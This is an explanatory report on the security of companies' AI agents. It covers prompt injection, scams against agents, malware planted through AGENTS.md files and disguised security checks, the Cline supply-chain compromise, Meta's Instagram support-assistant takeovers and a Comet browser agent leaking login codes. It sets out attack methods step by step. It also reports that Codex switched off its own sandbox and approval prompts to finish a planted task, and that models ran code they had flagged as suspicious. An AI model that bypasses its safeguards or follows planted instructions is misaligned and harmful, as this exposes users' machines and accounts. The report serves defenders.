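# Security of AI agents in companies: malware, account takeover and scams

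## What a company's AI agents do and how outsiders can steer them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it browse the web, send mail, run code or pay an invoice. Companies use agents to write software, sort support tickets, search internal documents and deal with suppliers. For that work, an agent needs access to the company's systems and has to read material that people outside the company wrote. This combination creates a security problem because an outsider may be able to write text that makes the agent misuse its access, without stealing a password or finding a software flaw.

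Agents are now common in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey. Of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said their company was scaling agents (using them beyond pilot projects) in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller companies, the share stayed at 22 percent.

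The products differ in how people operate them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. Twelve are chat applications with tools. One of these, Claude Code, is also a coding agent, which reads and writes software and can run commands on a computer. Five are mainly browser agents, such as ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity Comet, which operate a web browser, often while logged in as their user. The other thirteen automate business processes and can start without a person. An incoming email or a change in a database often triggers them, as the trade publication Digital Commerce 360 (2026) noted. The AI Agent Index website (2025) places browser agents at levels 4 and 5 of a five-level scale of autonomy, where the user only approves the agent's actions or watches. Business agents reach levels 3 to 5 once companies deploy them.

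### From email to payment

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice to a company's accounts mailbox and asks for payment. The email starts an ordinary program that calls the model. The program combines the company's standing instructions for handling invoices, a list of available tools, and the email into one text. The model takes in that text and produces more text. If its output is a tool request with the details filled in, such as a lookup of the order number in the purchasing system, the program performs the lookup and adds the result to the text. The model runs again on the longer text. The order exists and the amounts match, so the model's next output is a request to use the payment tool. The program submits the payment and adds the confirmation to the text. The model next drafts a reply to the supplier. After that, it produces a closing note instead of a tool request, which ends the loop.

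The model only writes a request. The program contacts the bank and carries out the request with a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, key, token or logged-in session. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the action a model selects is distinct from the permission the system exercises. A badly chosen action does little harm if the credential gives little access. This is the reason for least privilege, the rule of giving a person or program only the access its task requires.

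Chen and colleagues write each pass through the loop as a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). It gives the choice of action *a* at step *t*, given what the agent has kept from earlier steps (*h*), what it observes now (*o*), the user's goal (*g*) and the constraints on the task (*c*). In the invoice example, the company supplies *g* and *c*, and the supplier's email is part of *o*. Because the agent carries earlier observations forward, the supplier's words also enter *h* and stay there through every later step, including the payment. Some agents also keep a memory between tasks, so the words can remain after the task ends.

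### Why orders and data look alike

The formula separates the goal from the observation, but a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasted this with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the centre in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attack nearly 30 years old, text that a stranger types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can properly prevent this because a database engine treats commands and data differently, and a programmer can fix in advance which is which. A language model makes no such distinction, and David C thinks it may never do so.

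Telephone networks once had the same weakness. They carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could whistle commands into the handset (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*). A redesign fixed this by giving the commands their own channel.

The nearest thing a language model has to a separate channel is a set of role tags, which label each stretch of text as the company's instructions, the user's request, the model's own reasoning or a tool's output. Training is supposed to make the model follow the user's request and treat tool output only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model's internal representation of a passage's role depends on its tag. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, so the classifiers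 could learn only differences caused by the tags. They then ran the classifiers on a conversation about gardening with a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. The classifiers gave passages of the model's reasoning an average probability of being reasoning of 85 percent with the correct tags, 83 percent with no tags, and 85 percent when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as the user's words.

So the style of the writing determined the result, and the tag made almost no difference. The same measurement also predicted real failures. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack worked in 2 percent of cases where the classifiers measured the least confusion about who was speaking, and in 70 percent where they measured the most.

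In the invoice example, the model can treat a sentence in the supplier's email as an instruction from the company if it sounds like one. Training makes this less likely but does not rule it out. David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges induces to act on their behalf.

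### Three ways to steer an agent

Some agents serve the public, so outsiders can make requests of them directly. For example, a stranger might open a company's help chat for suppliers and ask to change the bank details on file. If the agent can make the change and no other system checks who is asking, the stranger may not need to trick it. Attackers took over Instagram accounts through a support assistant of this kind. When a stranger's text makes the model follow the stranger's instructions instead of its own, the attack is called prompt injection. It is direct prompt injection if the attacker sends the text to the agent themselves.

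In indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need to talk to the model, but leaves instructions in content that somebody else's model will later read. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had generally assumed that the person typing was the attacker. The instructions can be in a web page that a search retrieves, an email that an assistant processes, or text that the attacker persuades a user to paste in. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications, and argued that a model reading untrusted text is much like a computer running untrusted code. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV that gets the recruiter's screening model to approve them.

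Models have improved a great deal since 2023 but are still vulnerable to indirect injection. In a competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, 464 people made more than 272,000 indirect injection attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least some of the time (Dziemian, 2026).

Outsiders' words can reach an agent through the results its tools return, not only through the emails and web pages that companies tend to see as risky. In The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer describes making ordinary queries through the cloud provider's official command-line tool. Some returned errors containing instructions for AI agents to provide the user's login name, the computer's public internet address and the agent's own operating instructions, none of which the queries required. Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure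 against automated abuse and said it would stop. Nothing shows that any agent complied, and much of the technical detail comes from one person's machine. The developer checked the connection and found a valid certificate for the provider's own domain, so the sender was genuine, but a certificate doesn't establish whether an agent should follow the instructions it receives.

An attacker can also lie to the agent. The supplier's email from the earlier example could contain no hidden text or instructions, only the false statement that the supplier has changed banks. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would miss this email because it contains none. An agent that updates the record and pays has followed its instructions faithfully. This is a scam against an agent, meaning deception that uses false claims to lead an agent to a harmful act, with or without injected instructions.

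Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Long Con on the Web*, tested a slower version on coding agents. A fraudulent website first gave several rounds of correct, checkable help with a business task, then, on its last page, presented a harmful action as the next step of the procedure. Xu and colleagues call that page an injection, since it contains instructions for the agent, so the attack is not clearly distinct from indirect prompt injection. But the request is visible and fits the task, which makes it much harder to spot than an unrelated command in the middle of a recipe.

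### How far the comparison with employees goes

Fraudsters have long used the same approach on office staff. Security specialists call it social engineering, which means manipulating the people who run a system in order to get into it. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks on agents increasingly take this form. Most of the attacks OpenAI knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. Those that succeed tend to read like plausible office correspondence, and detecting them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

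OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can hand out refunds. Customers sometimes claim that a refund never arrived, or make threats. Because the worker might be fooled, the employer caps refunds and has other systems flag suspicious mail. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a company would place on a human in the same position, and building those for the agent.

The company has also used the comparison to lower expectations. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), it wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The technology news site The Decoder called the comparison misleading, and the objection has some merit. A clerk may fall for a forged email from the finance director, but will not mistake a line in the small print of an invoice for the director's order, and can phone to check if something seems off. A clerk also remembers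 yesterday's odd messages, which an agent does not do unless somebody has given it a memory. The comparison is sound on the remedy, which is to limit what one deceived worker can do, but weaker on the cause, because an agent, unlike a person, receives its employer's orders and a stranger's letter as one undivided text.

### What the outsider controls

Judging a deployment's security requires assumptions about the attacker, which security engineers call a threat model. The usual threat model for agents assumes an outsider with limited power, who can write some of the text the agent will read on a web page, in an email or in a support chat, but does not control the company's instructions, the model or the credentials. In the study by Xu and colleagues, for example, the attacker runs a public website and has no access to the company's internal systems.

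The assumption is stronger than it looks in one respect, because the attacker in that study had to know the company's workflow and roughly what the agent would search for. The agents also used a local search engine that the researchers had loaded with the fraudulent pages. This is a fair way to test what happens once an agent reaches such a site, but it doesn't show how often an agent would reach one.

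The company chooses the agent's tools, its permissions and the environment it runs in. For instance, it can run the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can read, change or contact. The user is the employee or customer the agent works for, and often bears the loss, but when an agent serves the public, the user may be the attacker. Platforms such as search engines, mail services, software repositories and cloud providers influence what the agent reads by bringing it outside content. A platform can also write the instructions itself, as the Alibaba Cloud episode shows.

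A stronger attacker has already broken into part of the company's systems or tools. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The scenario illustrates how the size of the loss depends more on the agent's access than on the attacker's own.

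### The harms and how researchers count them

An agent can download and run malware, which is software that harms the computer it runs on or gives an attacker control of it. The attacker may then attempt lateral movement, which means using one compromised system or account to reach others. An agent can also enable an account takeover, in which an attacker gains control of someone else's account. For example, the agent might pass on a password or the code for multi-factor authentication (a login that requires a second proof of identity besides the password). Finally, an agent can fall for a scam and pay, order or sign something because of a false claim.

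The standard measure of how easily this happens is the attack success rate, the share of test scenarios or attempts in which an attack achieves its goal. The rate depends on which of the two is counted. Gray Swan's competition divided successful attempts by all attempts. Xu and colleagues instead counted scenarios. They built 56 simulated company environments, allowed up to two tries in each, and scored a success if either try produced the harmful change on the server. Their attack succeeded in 71.4 percent of scenarios, averaged over three coding agents.

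An attacker can often repeat an attack for free, and each new attempt raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each independent attempt has probability *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 2 percent of the time therefore has about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured this effect on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The attacks tried to make the agent carry out five tasks, and their average success rate rose from 57 percent with one attempt to 80 percent with 25. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57 percent chance of success, the second figure would have been close to 100 percent, so the attacks must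 have kept failing on some tasks however often the testers tried. The average also gives every task equal weight, although one was sending a harmless email to a stranger and another was downloading and running a malicious script.

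## How agents are led to download and run malware

Malware usually infects a computer through an agent only if the agent makes two mistakes, downloading a harmful file and then running it. The file does nothing until it runs, so a defender can stop the attack at either step, by controlling downloads or by running code in a sandbox.

A coding agent downloads and runs code all day, which would be unusual enough on an accountant's computer to attract attention. Developers build most software partly from packages, bundles of ready-made code that they download from public libraries such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. An agent fixing a bug in an unfamiliar project will typically read the setup notes, install the packages they list, run a script that a colleague wrote to prepare test data, and then run the tests. At each of these steps the computer may run code that the agent's user has never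 read, so an attacker only has to add one more item to what the agent installs or runs.

A package can contain an installation script, which the package manager (the program that downloads packages) may run as soon as the download finishes. An agent that decides to download such a package has in effect also decided to run its script, before anyone has inspected it.

In early demonstrations, researchers did little to disguise the harmful step. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of a computer-use agent, which operates a desktop by reading screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Within days the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a demonstration called *ZombAIs*, in which the agent opened a web page containing a request to download and launch a "support tool". The agent clicked the link, found the file and ran it, which gave Rehberger's server control of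 the test machine. Most attacks that researchers have demonstrated since then make the harmful step look like part of the agent's task.

### The decision to fetch

An agent that needs a package learns its name and location from text, which can be wrong even when its author is honest. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* covers research from August 2026 on llms.txt, a file that websites publish to guide language models through their documentation. The researchers found unclaimed references in these files on 120 domains. Whoever claims such a reference controls what an agent receives from it. Agents inside corporate networks installed code this way, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, apparently about the same research, reports that some of them were at very large companies.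 These companies needed to check the package itself, because confirming that the documentation came from its real publisher would not have protected them.

In October 2026 the bad directions came from an AGENTS.md file on the user's own computer. AGENTS.md is a plain text file of standing instructions that developers put in a project folder to tell coding agents which tools to use and how to run the tests. OpenAI's coding agent Codex and several other products read it when they start up and follow it. Claude Code's equivalent is CLAUDE.md.

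*Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22 by Forever Security, describes an incident that the company's own researchers investigated. Forever Security sells software that monitors AI agents. On a customer's machine, that software stopped a coding agent from installing an npm package that security researchers already knew to be malicious, and none of the package's code ran. Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, the company's researchers, traced the instruction to install the package to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. The file read like ordinary engineering notes, with the instruction near the end. Nobody could establish how the file had got there.

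Weizman and Samet think a website could have put the file in the Downloads folder. A web page can save a file there without a click, and can choose its name and contents. Operating systems stop a downloaded program from running until the user approves it, but they don't do this for text files, which were harmless until agents began to treat some of them as instructions. The two researchers built a page that saved a file without a click, which shows that the method works, but not that this attacker used it. In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, the security engineer Marc David (2026) reports that the news site BleepingComputer tested this and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, though they displayed a download notification, while Brave asked for approval.

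The attack also works only if someone starts an agent in the Downloads folder. People do this to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded. Forever Security says that about half of its customers run a coding agent there. Those customers are companies, so the figure may mean only that at least one employee at each does this, and it is weak evidence of how common the habit is among employees.

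To find out what would have happened without the interruption, Weizman and Samet ran the attacker's file in an isolated virtual machine. Codex completed the installation in more than 90 percent of attempts (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*). Most of these attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder it trusts, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. The agent changed its own settings, then installed the package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would also run the attacker's command, in any project the user opened.

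During the attack, Codex also started a second copy of itself with the sandbox and the approval prompts switched off. Accounts differ on why. Marc David attributes it to an instruction in the planted file. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) explains that the sandbox had blocked network access, and quotes Forever Security's description of the override as "a flag the model wrote itself". If the second account is right, the agent removed its own safeguard to finish the task. That is a worse failure than obeying a bad instruction, because an attacker would not need to know that the safeguard was there.

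Weizman and Samet wrote a different file for Claude Code. It presented a settings change as a connection to the company's internal gateway, but the change sent the agent's traffic and the user's login token to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code made the change in about half of attempts. According to KIberblick, the researchers also got their own code to run within the same session in about a fifth of attempts. The two products shouldn't be ranked by these figures because the attacks had different goals and used different files, though the researchers did find Claude harder to fool.

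All of the rates come from a company that sells protection against this attack, and Marc David could not independently check its figures on customers. He describes the campaign behind the package as delivering malware to Windows, but the planted file relied on a macOS feature, so it is uncertain what a successful installation would have done to this customer.

Forever Security overstates its case when it argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. Claude Code normally asks a person before it makes a settings change like the one in the test, and KIberblick reports that this prompt stopped the attack about half the time. A vendor could also refuse to treat Downloads as a project folder, or stop an agent from editing its own machine-wide settings. KIberblick had no statement from either company as of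 October 27. Until vendors add such protections, the simplest precaution is for employees to start agents only in folders whose contents they know.

Attackers can plant such a file through software packages as well as the web. In a laboratory test, NVIDIA's internal security testers found that a malicious package could leave AGENTS.md instructions that Codex then followed. NVIDIA concedes that an attacker in this position can already run some code, but the instructions also let the attacker influence the software that the agent goes on to write.

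### The decision to run

Sometimes the file is already on the computer or arrives as a side effect of the agent's work, and the agent only has to run it. In *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection*, Udinmwen (2026) describes a demonstration by 0din, Mozilla's AI security program, in which Claude Code worked on a code repository that contained nothing malicious. While trying to fix an error, the agent ran an attack that the researchers had stored outside the repository, which gave them remote control of the computer. The attack was not in the repository, so scanning it beforehand would have found nothing. A person might have done the same, as Internet users have long pasted commands from forums to get rid of errors.

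The *Exploit Brief*, published in July 2026 by the AI Now Institute, a research organization that often criticizes the AI industry, tests an attack called Friendly Fire on an agent whose whole task is to look for danger. The researchers took a copy of a real open-source library, added a malicious program to it, and disguised the program as part of a security check that the library's documentation recommended. They then asked the agent to perform security testing on the library. The request was harmless, and Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise their products for this kind of work.

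The researchers tested Claude Code (four versions, from 2.1.116 to 2.1.199) with the models Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex (version 0.142.4) with GPT-5.5. Both ran in modes that reduce interruptions by having a second AI system approve the commands it considers safe and refer only the rest to a person. Both agents read the documentation, inspected the disguised program, concluded that it was safe, and ran it without asking the user. The researchers designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it worked unchanged on the other three models.

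The agents did not reliably stop when they found suspicious evidence. In some runs, Sonnet 5 identified that the added files did not belong to the official library. In others, Opus 4.8 found that the program did not match the source code it was supposedly built from. Both models ran the program anyway.

The brief contrasts this with a real incident from May 2026, in which the maintainer of a Java testing tool, annoyed by AI-written code, added an instruction for agents to delete the tool's tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. A recommendation to run the project's security checker before submitting work is harder to recognize as an attack than an open order to destroy files, because in most projects it is good practice.

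The institute reports that the researchers repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but gives no success rate. It also found that the attack fell outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies, which define the security problems each company accepts reports about. The researchers contacted both companies anyway and offered to help them reproduce the attack. The brief doesn't mention a reply.

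The institute's main recommendation is that no agent should take in untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems. Taken literally, this would rule out most coding agents, because they routinely read other people's code. The institute doubts that a sandbox or human approval would make this safe, because attackers have found flaws in sandboxes and people who approve hundreds of requests stop reading them. But its own attack ended as soon as the program ran and did not include an attempt to escape a sandbox. The experiment supports a narrower rule that an agent reviewing suspicious code should not be able to run it on a computer that holds anything valuable.

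In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) also examined the sandbox. They studied 12 open-source agents for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). In their scenario, an adversary controls the system under test and uses it to attack the tester. The researchers arranged the target so that running the adversary's code looked like progress on the test, without injecting any explicit instructions. This worked almost every time, even on agents that used Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the models did not detect the harmful code when they inspected it directly.

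In 10 of the 12 products, the researchers could go on to take over the operator's computer. Three of those 10 had no sandbox, so the agent's first mistake was enough to let them in. Of the nine products with a sandbox, seven failed to contain the attack, mainly because their components were poorly separated and had more access than they needed. The researchers found no reliable way out of the other two. Whether a sandbox worked depended on how the developers had built it, so these failures don't show that sandboxes are useless. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that designers should assume the model will behave maliciously and limit the damage it can do, whether or not anyone ever solves prompt injection.

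These products run in an unusually hostile setting, where the adversary controls nearly everything the agent sees. In office work, the danger may be a single bad file in an otherwise normal task. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this situation called OS-Blind, with 300 hand-written tasks for computer-use agents. Every task begins with a request that an ordinary user might make. The harm comes either from something in the environment, such as a phishing page, or from carrying out the request itself.

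The tasks fall into 12 categories, and 32 of the tasks involve malware. In those 32, the user's wording gives the agent no reason to refuse, because the danger is in the file the agent handles. The agents worked in a virtual machine with up to 20 steps per task, or 15 for the Claude models, which cost more to run. Ding and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it caused a concrete harm. Opening a phishing page, for instance, did not count unless the agent submitted personal information. Each agent ran every task three times, and the attack counted as successful if any run ended in harm, which makes the rates below higher than they would be for a single run.

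For most tasks, a language model judged the outcome using notes by human experts on what would count as harm in that task. Its judgments closely matched those of human experts on the two systems where the researchers compared them.

Attacks succeeded on 27 of the 32 malware tasks (84.4 percent) against EvoCUA-8B, a small open model, and on 29 (90.6 percent) against a larger version. The larger model was better at completing tasks, including harmful ones. None of the open models explicitly refused any task in any category. Attacks succeeded less often against Anthropic's models. Across the eight categories where the harm comes from the agent's own actions, including malware, the attack success rate was 62.4 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 40.4 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. Over all 300 tasks, it was 73 percent for Sonnet and 48 percent for Opus.

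Ding and colleagues also rewrote the harmless requests as openly malicious ones, and the success rate fell sharply. The models could recognize the harm when the user stated it. They also tended to refuse within the first few steps or not at all. This helps attackers, because in a realistic task the agent does some useful work before it reaches the harmful file. Adding a general safety warning to the agent's instructions gave only limited protection.

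Attacks succeeded more often when the work was divided among several agents. When GPT-5 split each task into parts and Claude 4.5 Sonnet operated the computer, the attack success rate over all tasks rose from 73 percent to 92.7 percent. Most of the increase came from the division itself rather than from GPT-5's planning, since the rate was still about 91 percent when Sonnet did both jobs. The operating agent received instructions for one small part, such as opening a file, and could no longer tell what the whole task would do. Companies often split work among agents because it helps them complete more tasks, and this result suggests that they should test the combined system even if each model has passed on its own.

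The researchers selected these tasks because they were dangerous, so the rates don't measure how often a company's agents will run malware in a normal month. The Claude models in the study date from 2025. Newer models may well be more careful, but the Friendly Fire results suggest that the weakness still existed in July 2026.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Public reports describe far fewer real attacks than demonstrations. The AGENTS.md case involved a real attacker and a real target, but monitoring software intervened before the malware ran. The compromise of Cline, a coding agent, in February 2026 is the clearest case in which a fooled agent contributed to the installation of unwanted software on other people's computers.

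Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, somebody used a stolen token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program on npm. The only change from the previous version was an added installation script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that users had not asked for. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token. Cline says the unauthorized version delivered no malicious code and did not affect its code editor extensions. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, gives the same time and change.

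The theft of the token involved a Claude-based agent that Cline had used to sort the bug reports anyone can submit on GitHub, the site where Cline develops its software. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an attacker reportedly used prompt injection against this agent, then exploited a weakness in Cline's automated build system to obtain the credentials for publishing releases. The agent had to read strangers' text to do its job, but it did not need any path to the release process.

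*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, from the security vendor Grith, reports that Cline had a warning before the attack, when a researcher named Khan publicly disclosed the weakness on February 9. Cline removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials the next day, but deleted the wrong token. It discovered the mistake on February 11 and tried again, but a stolen token still worked on February 17. An unknown person, not Khan, carried out the attack after finding Khan's test and reusing it.

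Grith's headline overstates the damage. The 4,000 figure comes from StepSecurity, another security company, which counted roughly that many downloads during the eight hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. This is not a count of affected computers, since automated systems download packages too. Microsoft observed only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Still, the attacker chose to add a harmless program and could have put malware in the same release. The malware would have run on users' machines without any further mistake by an agent, because the package manager started the script during installation.

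In some similar-looking attacks, the attackers tamper with the tools around the agent instead of fooling the model. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file that attackers distributed inside what appeared to be a programming exercise. When a user opened the folder in a code editor, the file caused the editor to download and run code. Security products missed the file for several days, and Google has linked it to an attacker that it tracks. In another case, Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, hosted a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension in its marketplace for about 11 hours on October 29, 2026, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). An Anthropic employee said that the versions on Anthropic's official channels were unaffected. Better judgment by the model would not have helped in either case, so companies still need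 to verify the software they install.

No company in these cases is known to have lost money or data because an agent was tricked into running malware. This is only somewhat reassuring, because an agent that installs a malicious package leaves much the same log entries as one that installs a safe package. Forever Security caught its case only because the package was already on a list of known malware.

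### Signs that an agent has fetched or run something harmful

A reviewer should first check what prompted each installation. In an ordinary session, the prompt for a new package comes from the user's request or the project's own list of packages. In the AGENTS.md case, it came from a text file in a folder that was not a project. If the agent installed a package only because of a sentence in something it read, or to clear an error message, somebody should examine the package before the work continues. Instruction files that nobody on the team remembers writing are another warning sign, and KIberblick advises looking for them in the Downloads and home folders.

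Changes to the agent's own settings are stronger signs of an attack, because few tasks call for them. A reviewer can look for three changes seen in the AGENTS.md tests: an unfamiliar tool that starts with every session, a new address for traffic between the agent and its model, and a second copy of the agent running with fewer restrictions. Any of these can outlast the session or hide later activity, so deleting the original file is not enough.

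Other signs appear in the files themselves. A program may be missing from the official version of a library, or may not match its supposed source code. An update may install an unrelated second product, as happened with Cline. It also helps to search the agent's log for mentions of such discrepancies, because Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 sometimes noticed one and ran the program anyway. A mention followed by a command to run the file is strong evidence that the agent made this mistake.

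Asking the agent whether anything is wrong is a poor substitute for these checks. The AI Now researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the doctored library contained prompt injections, and neither model found them.

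## How agents hand over accounts and credentials

An outsider who wants a company's data may not need malware, because an agent may already have access to the accounts that hold the data. Leaving aside fake login pages, which are a kind of scam, agents can let outsiders in in three ways. A support agent that controls other people's accounts can give one to a stranger. An agent logged in as its user can expose that user's accounts. An agent that holds keys or tokens for its own work can publish them where an attacker will find them.

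A precaution that works in one of these situations may do nothing in another, so companies need to tell them apart. In 2026, multi-factor authentication kept attackers out of Instagram accounts even after the attackers had reset the passwords. It does not stop an agent that has already logged in, and the keys that programs use to identify themselves usually work without a second proof of identity.

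### Support agents with power over customers' accounts

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the assistant could reset passwords and do other account maintenance. Account recovery is risky to give to any assistant, human or AI, because the people who ask for help can't log in. The usual proof of identity is missing, and a thief's request looks much like the owner's.

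KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that on the last weekend of May, hackers put pro-Iranian images and messages on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Instructions for taking over accounts through the assistant were circulating on Telegram at the time. The hackers also claimed to have taken several very short account names, allegedly worth more than half a million dollars if resold. The cosmetics chain Sephora also lost control of its account.

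Meta described the cause in letters to state authorities. In its *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska, Meta calls the assistant High Touch Support. Locked-out users could ask it to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected the request if the address the person typed differed from the one on the account, but it did not check this properly, so it sent working reset links to strangers. Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) says that the breach affected 20,225 people, and that it began on April 17, 2026 and Meta discovered it on May 31.

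Reporters and Meta disagree about whether the AI was at fault. KrebsOnSecurity described a video, released by the hackers, in which an attacker tells the assistant to link an account to a new email address. The assistant then sends that address a one-time code that allows a password reset. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecommunications company Lumen, told the site that chatbots are as easy to trick as human support staff. Meta maintains in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and blames a bug in "a separate code path" for the missing check.

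Neither source is fully reliable. The video came from the attackers and could show only the conversation, not the software behind it. Meta could inspect the software but has a commercial interest in defending its AI product. The two versions differ on whether the assistant sent a code or a link, but in both, a stranger supplied an email address that did not belong to the account, and the system sent the means of resetting the password to that address.

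Meta's explanation of the failure fits that shared evidence better. The attackers lied by presenting somebody else's account as their own, but no report describes hidden instructions or an elaborate deception. The assistant was meant to take requests from people who could not log in, and it could not determine from a short chat who owned the account. A more cautious model might have turned away some of the attackers, but only a check against the address on file, which doesn't require AI, could have stopped them all.

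Meta described the bug as separate from the assistant, which understates the product's part in the failure. Meta also said that switching off the assistant took the faulty code out of service, so for customers the two were one system. The company let the assistant start password resets without making sure that the one check protecting account owners worked. Testing a reset request with the wrong email address would have exposed the problem.

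The same reasoning applies to a much smaller company whose support agent can change a supplier's bank details or a customer's delivery address. The program that makes the change has to verify the requester's identity, regardless of what the model infers from the conversation.

#### What multi-factor authentication prevented

Press reports disagree on whether a second login step protected Instagram users. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the hackers said their method failed on every account with multi-factor authentication. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that changing the email address let the hackers complete two-factor authentication. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, wrote that the flaw let people reset passwords on accounts without two-factor authentication.

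According to Meta's letter, an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Two-factor authentication did not prevent the reset itself, so an owner who used it might still have found that their password no longer worked. Tangermann may have mistaken the one-time code in the video, which confirmed the new email address, for a two-factor login code.

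Meta counted 20,225 people whose password somebody had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an unauthorized person had probably entered. Meta calls this an upper bound because some of these people may have used the tool to recover their own accounts. But the count leaves out people whose password an attacker reset without managing to log in, so the number of improper resets could be higher than 20,225, even though the number of takeovers is probably lower.

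Multi-factor authentication worked here because the reset did not remove it. If a support agent can also turn off the second step or change the phone number that receives the codes, its mistakes can defeat this protection too.

#### How Meta responded

Meta turned off the assistant on May 31, the day it discovered the abuse, and cancelled the reset links that the faulty code had produced. It then made every potentially affected account pass a security check before anyone could use it, and told the owners to choose new passwords. Meta told users in its *Notice of security incident* (2026), dated June 12, that it had fixed the bug and that the attackers might also have reached Facebook and Threads accounts connected to the Instagram ones. Meta did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had seen, but a hijacked account could have shown them private messages, contact details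 and the owner's date of birth.

The repair was quick, but the abuse had gone on for more than six weeks. Meta discovered it on the same day that, according to KrebsOnSecurity, word of the method began to spread on Telegram. Meta should have been able to detect it earlier, because the support system was sending reset links to thousands of addresses with no previous connection to the accounts, and an ordinary program can count such links.

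### Agents logged in as their user

The Instagram attackers had to ask for a password reset and then log in. A browser agent can save an attacker both steps, because its user is usually already logged in to their email, bank and company systems.

In August 2025, *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, described an early example involving Perplexity's browser, Comet. In the demonstration, a user asked Comet to summarize a Reddit page where an attacker had hidden instructions in a comment. The agent followed the instructions without any further action from the user. It read the user's Gmail to get a one-time login code for their Perplexity account, then posted the code and the user's email address as a public reply. The attacker could then use both to take over the account.

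A code sent by email normally shows that the person logging in controls the mailbox. In this case the agent also controlled the mailbox, so the code was no evidence that the person did. Any second login step that relies on an inbox the agent can read has the same defect.

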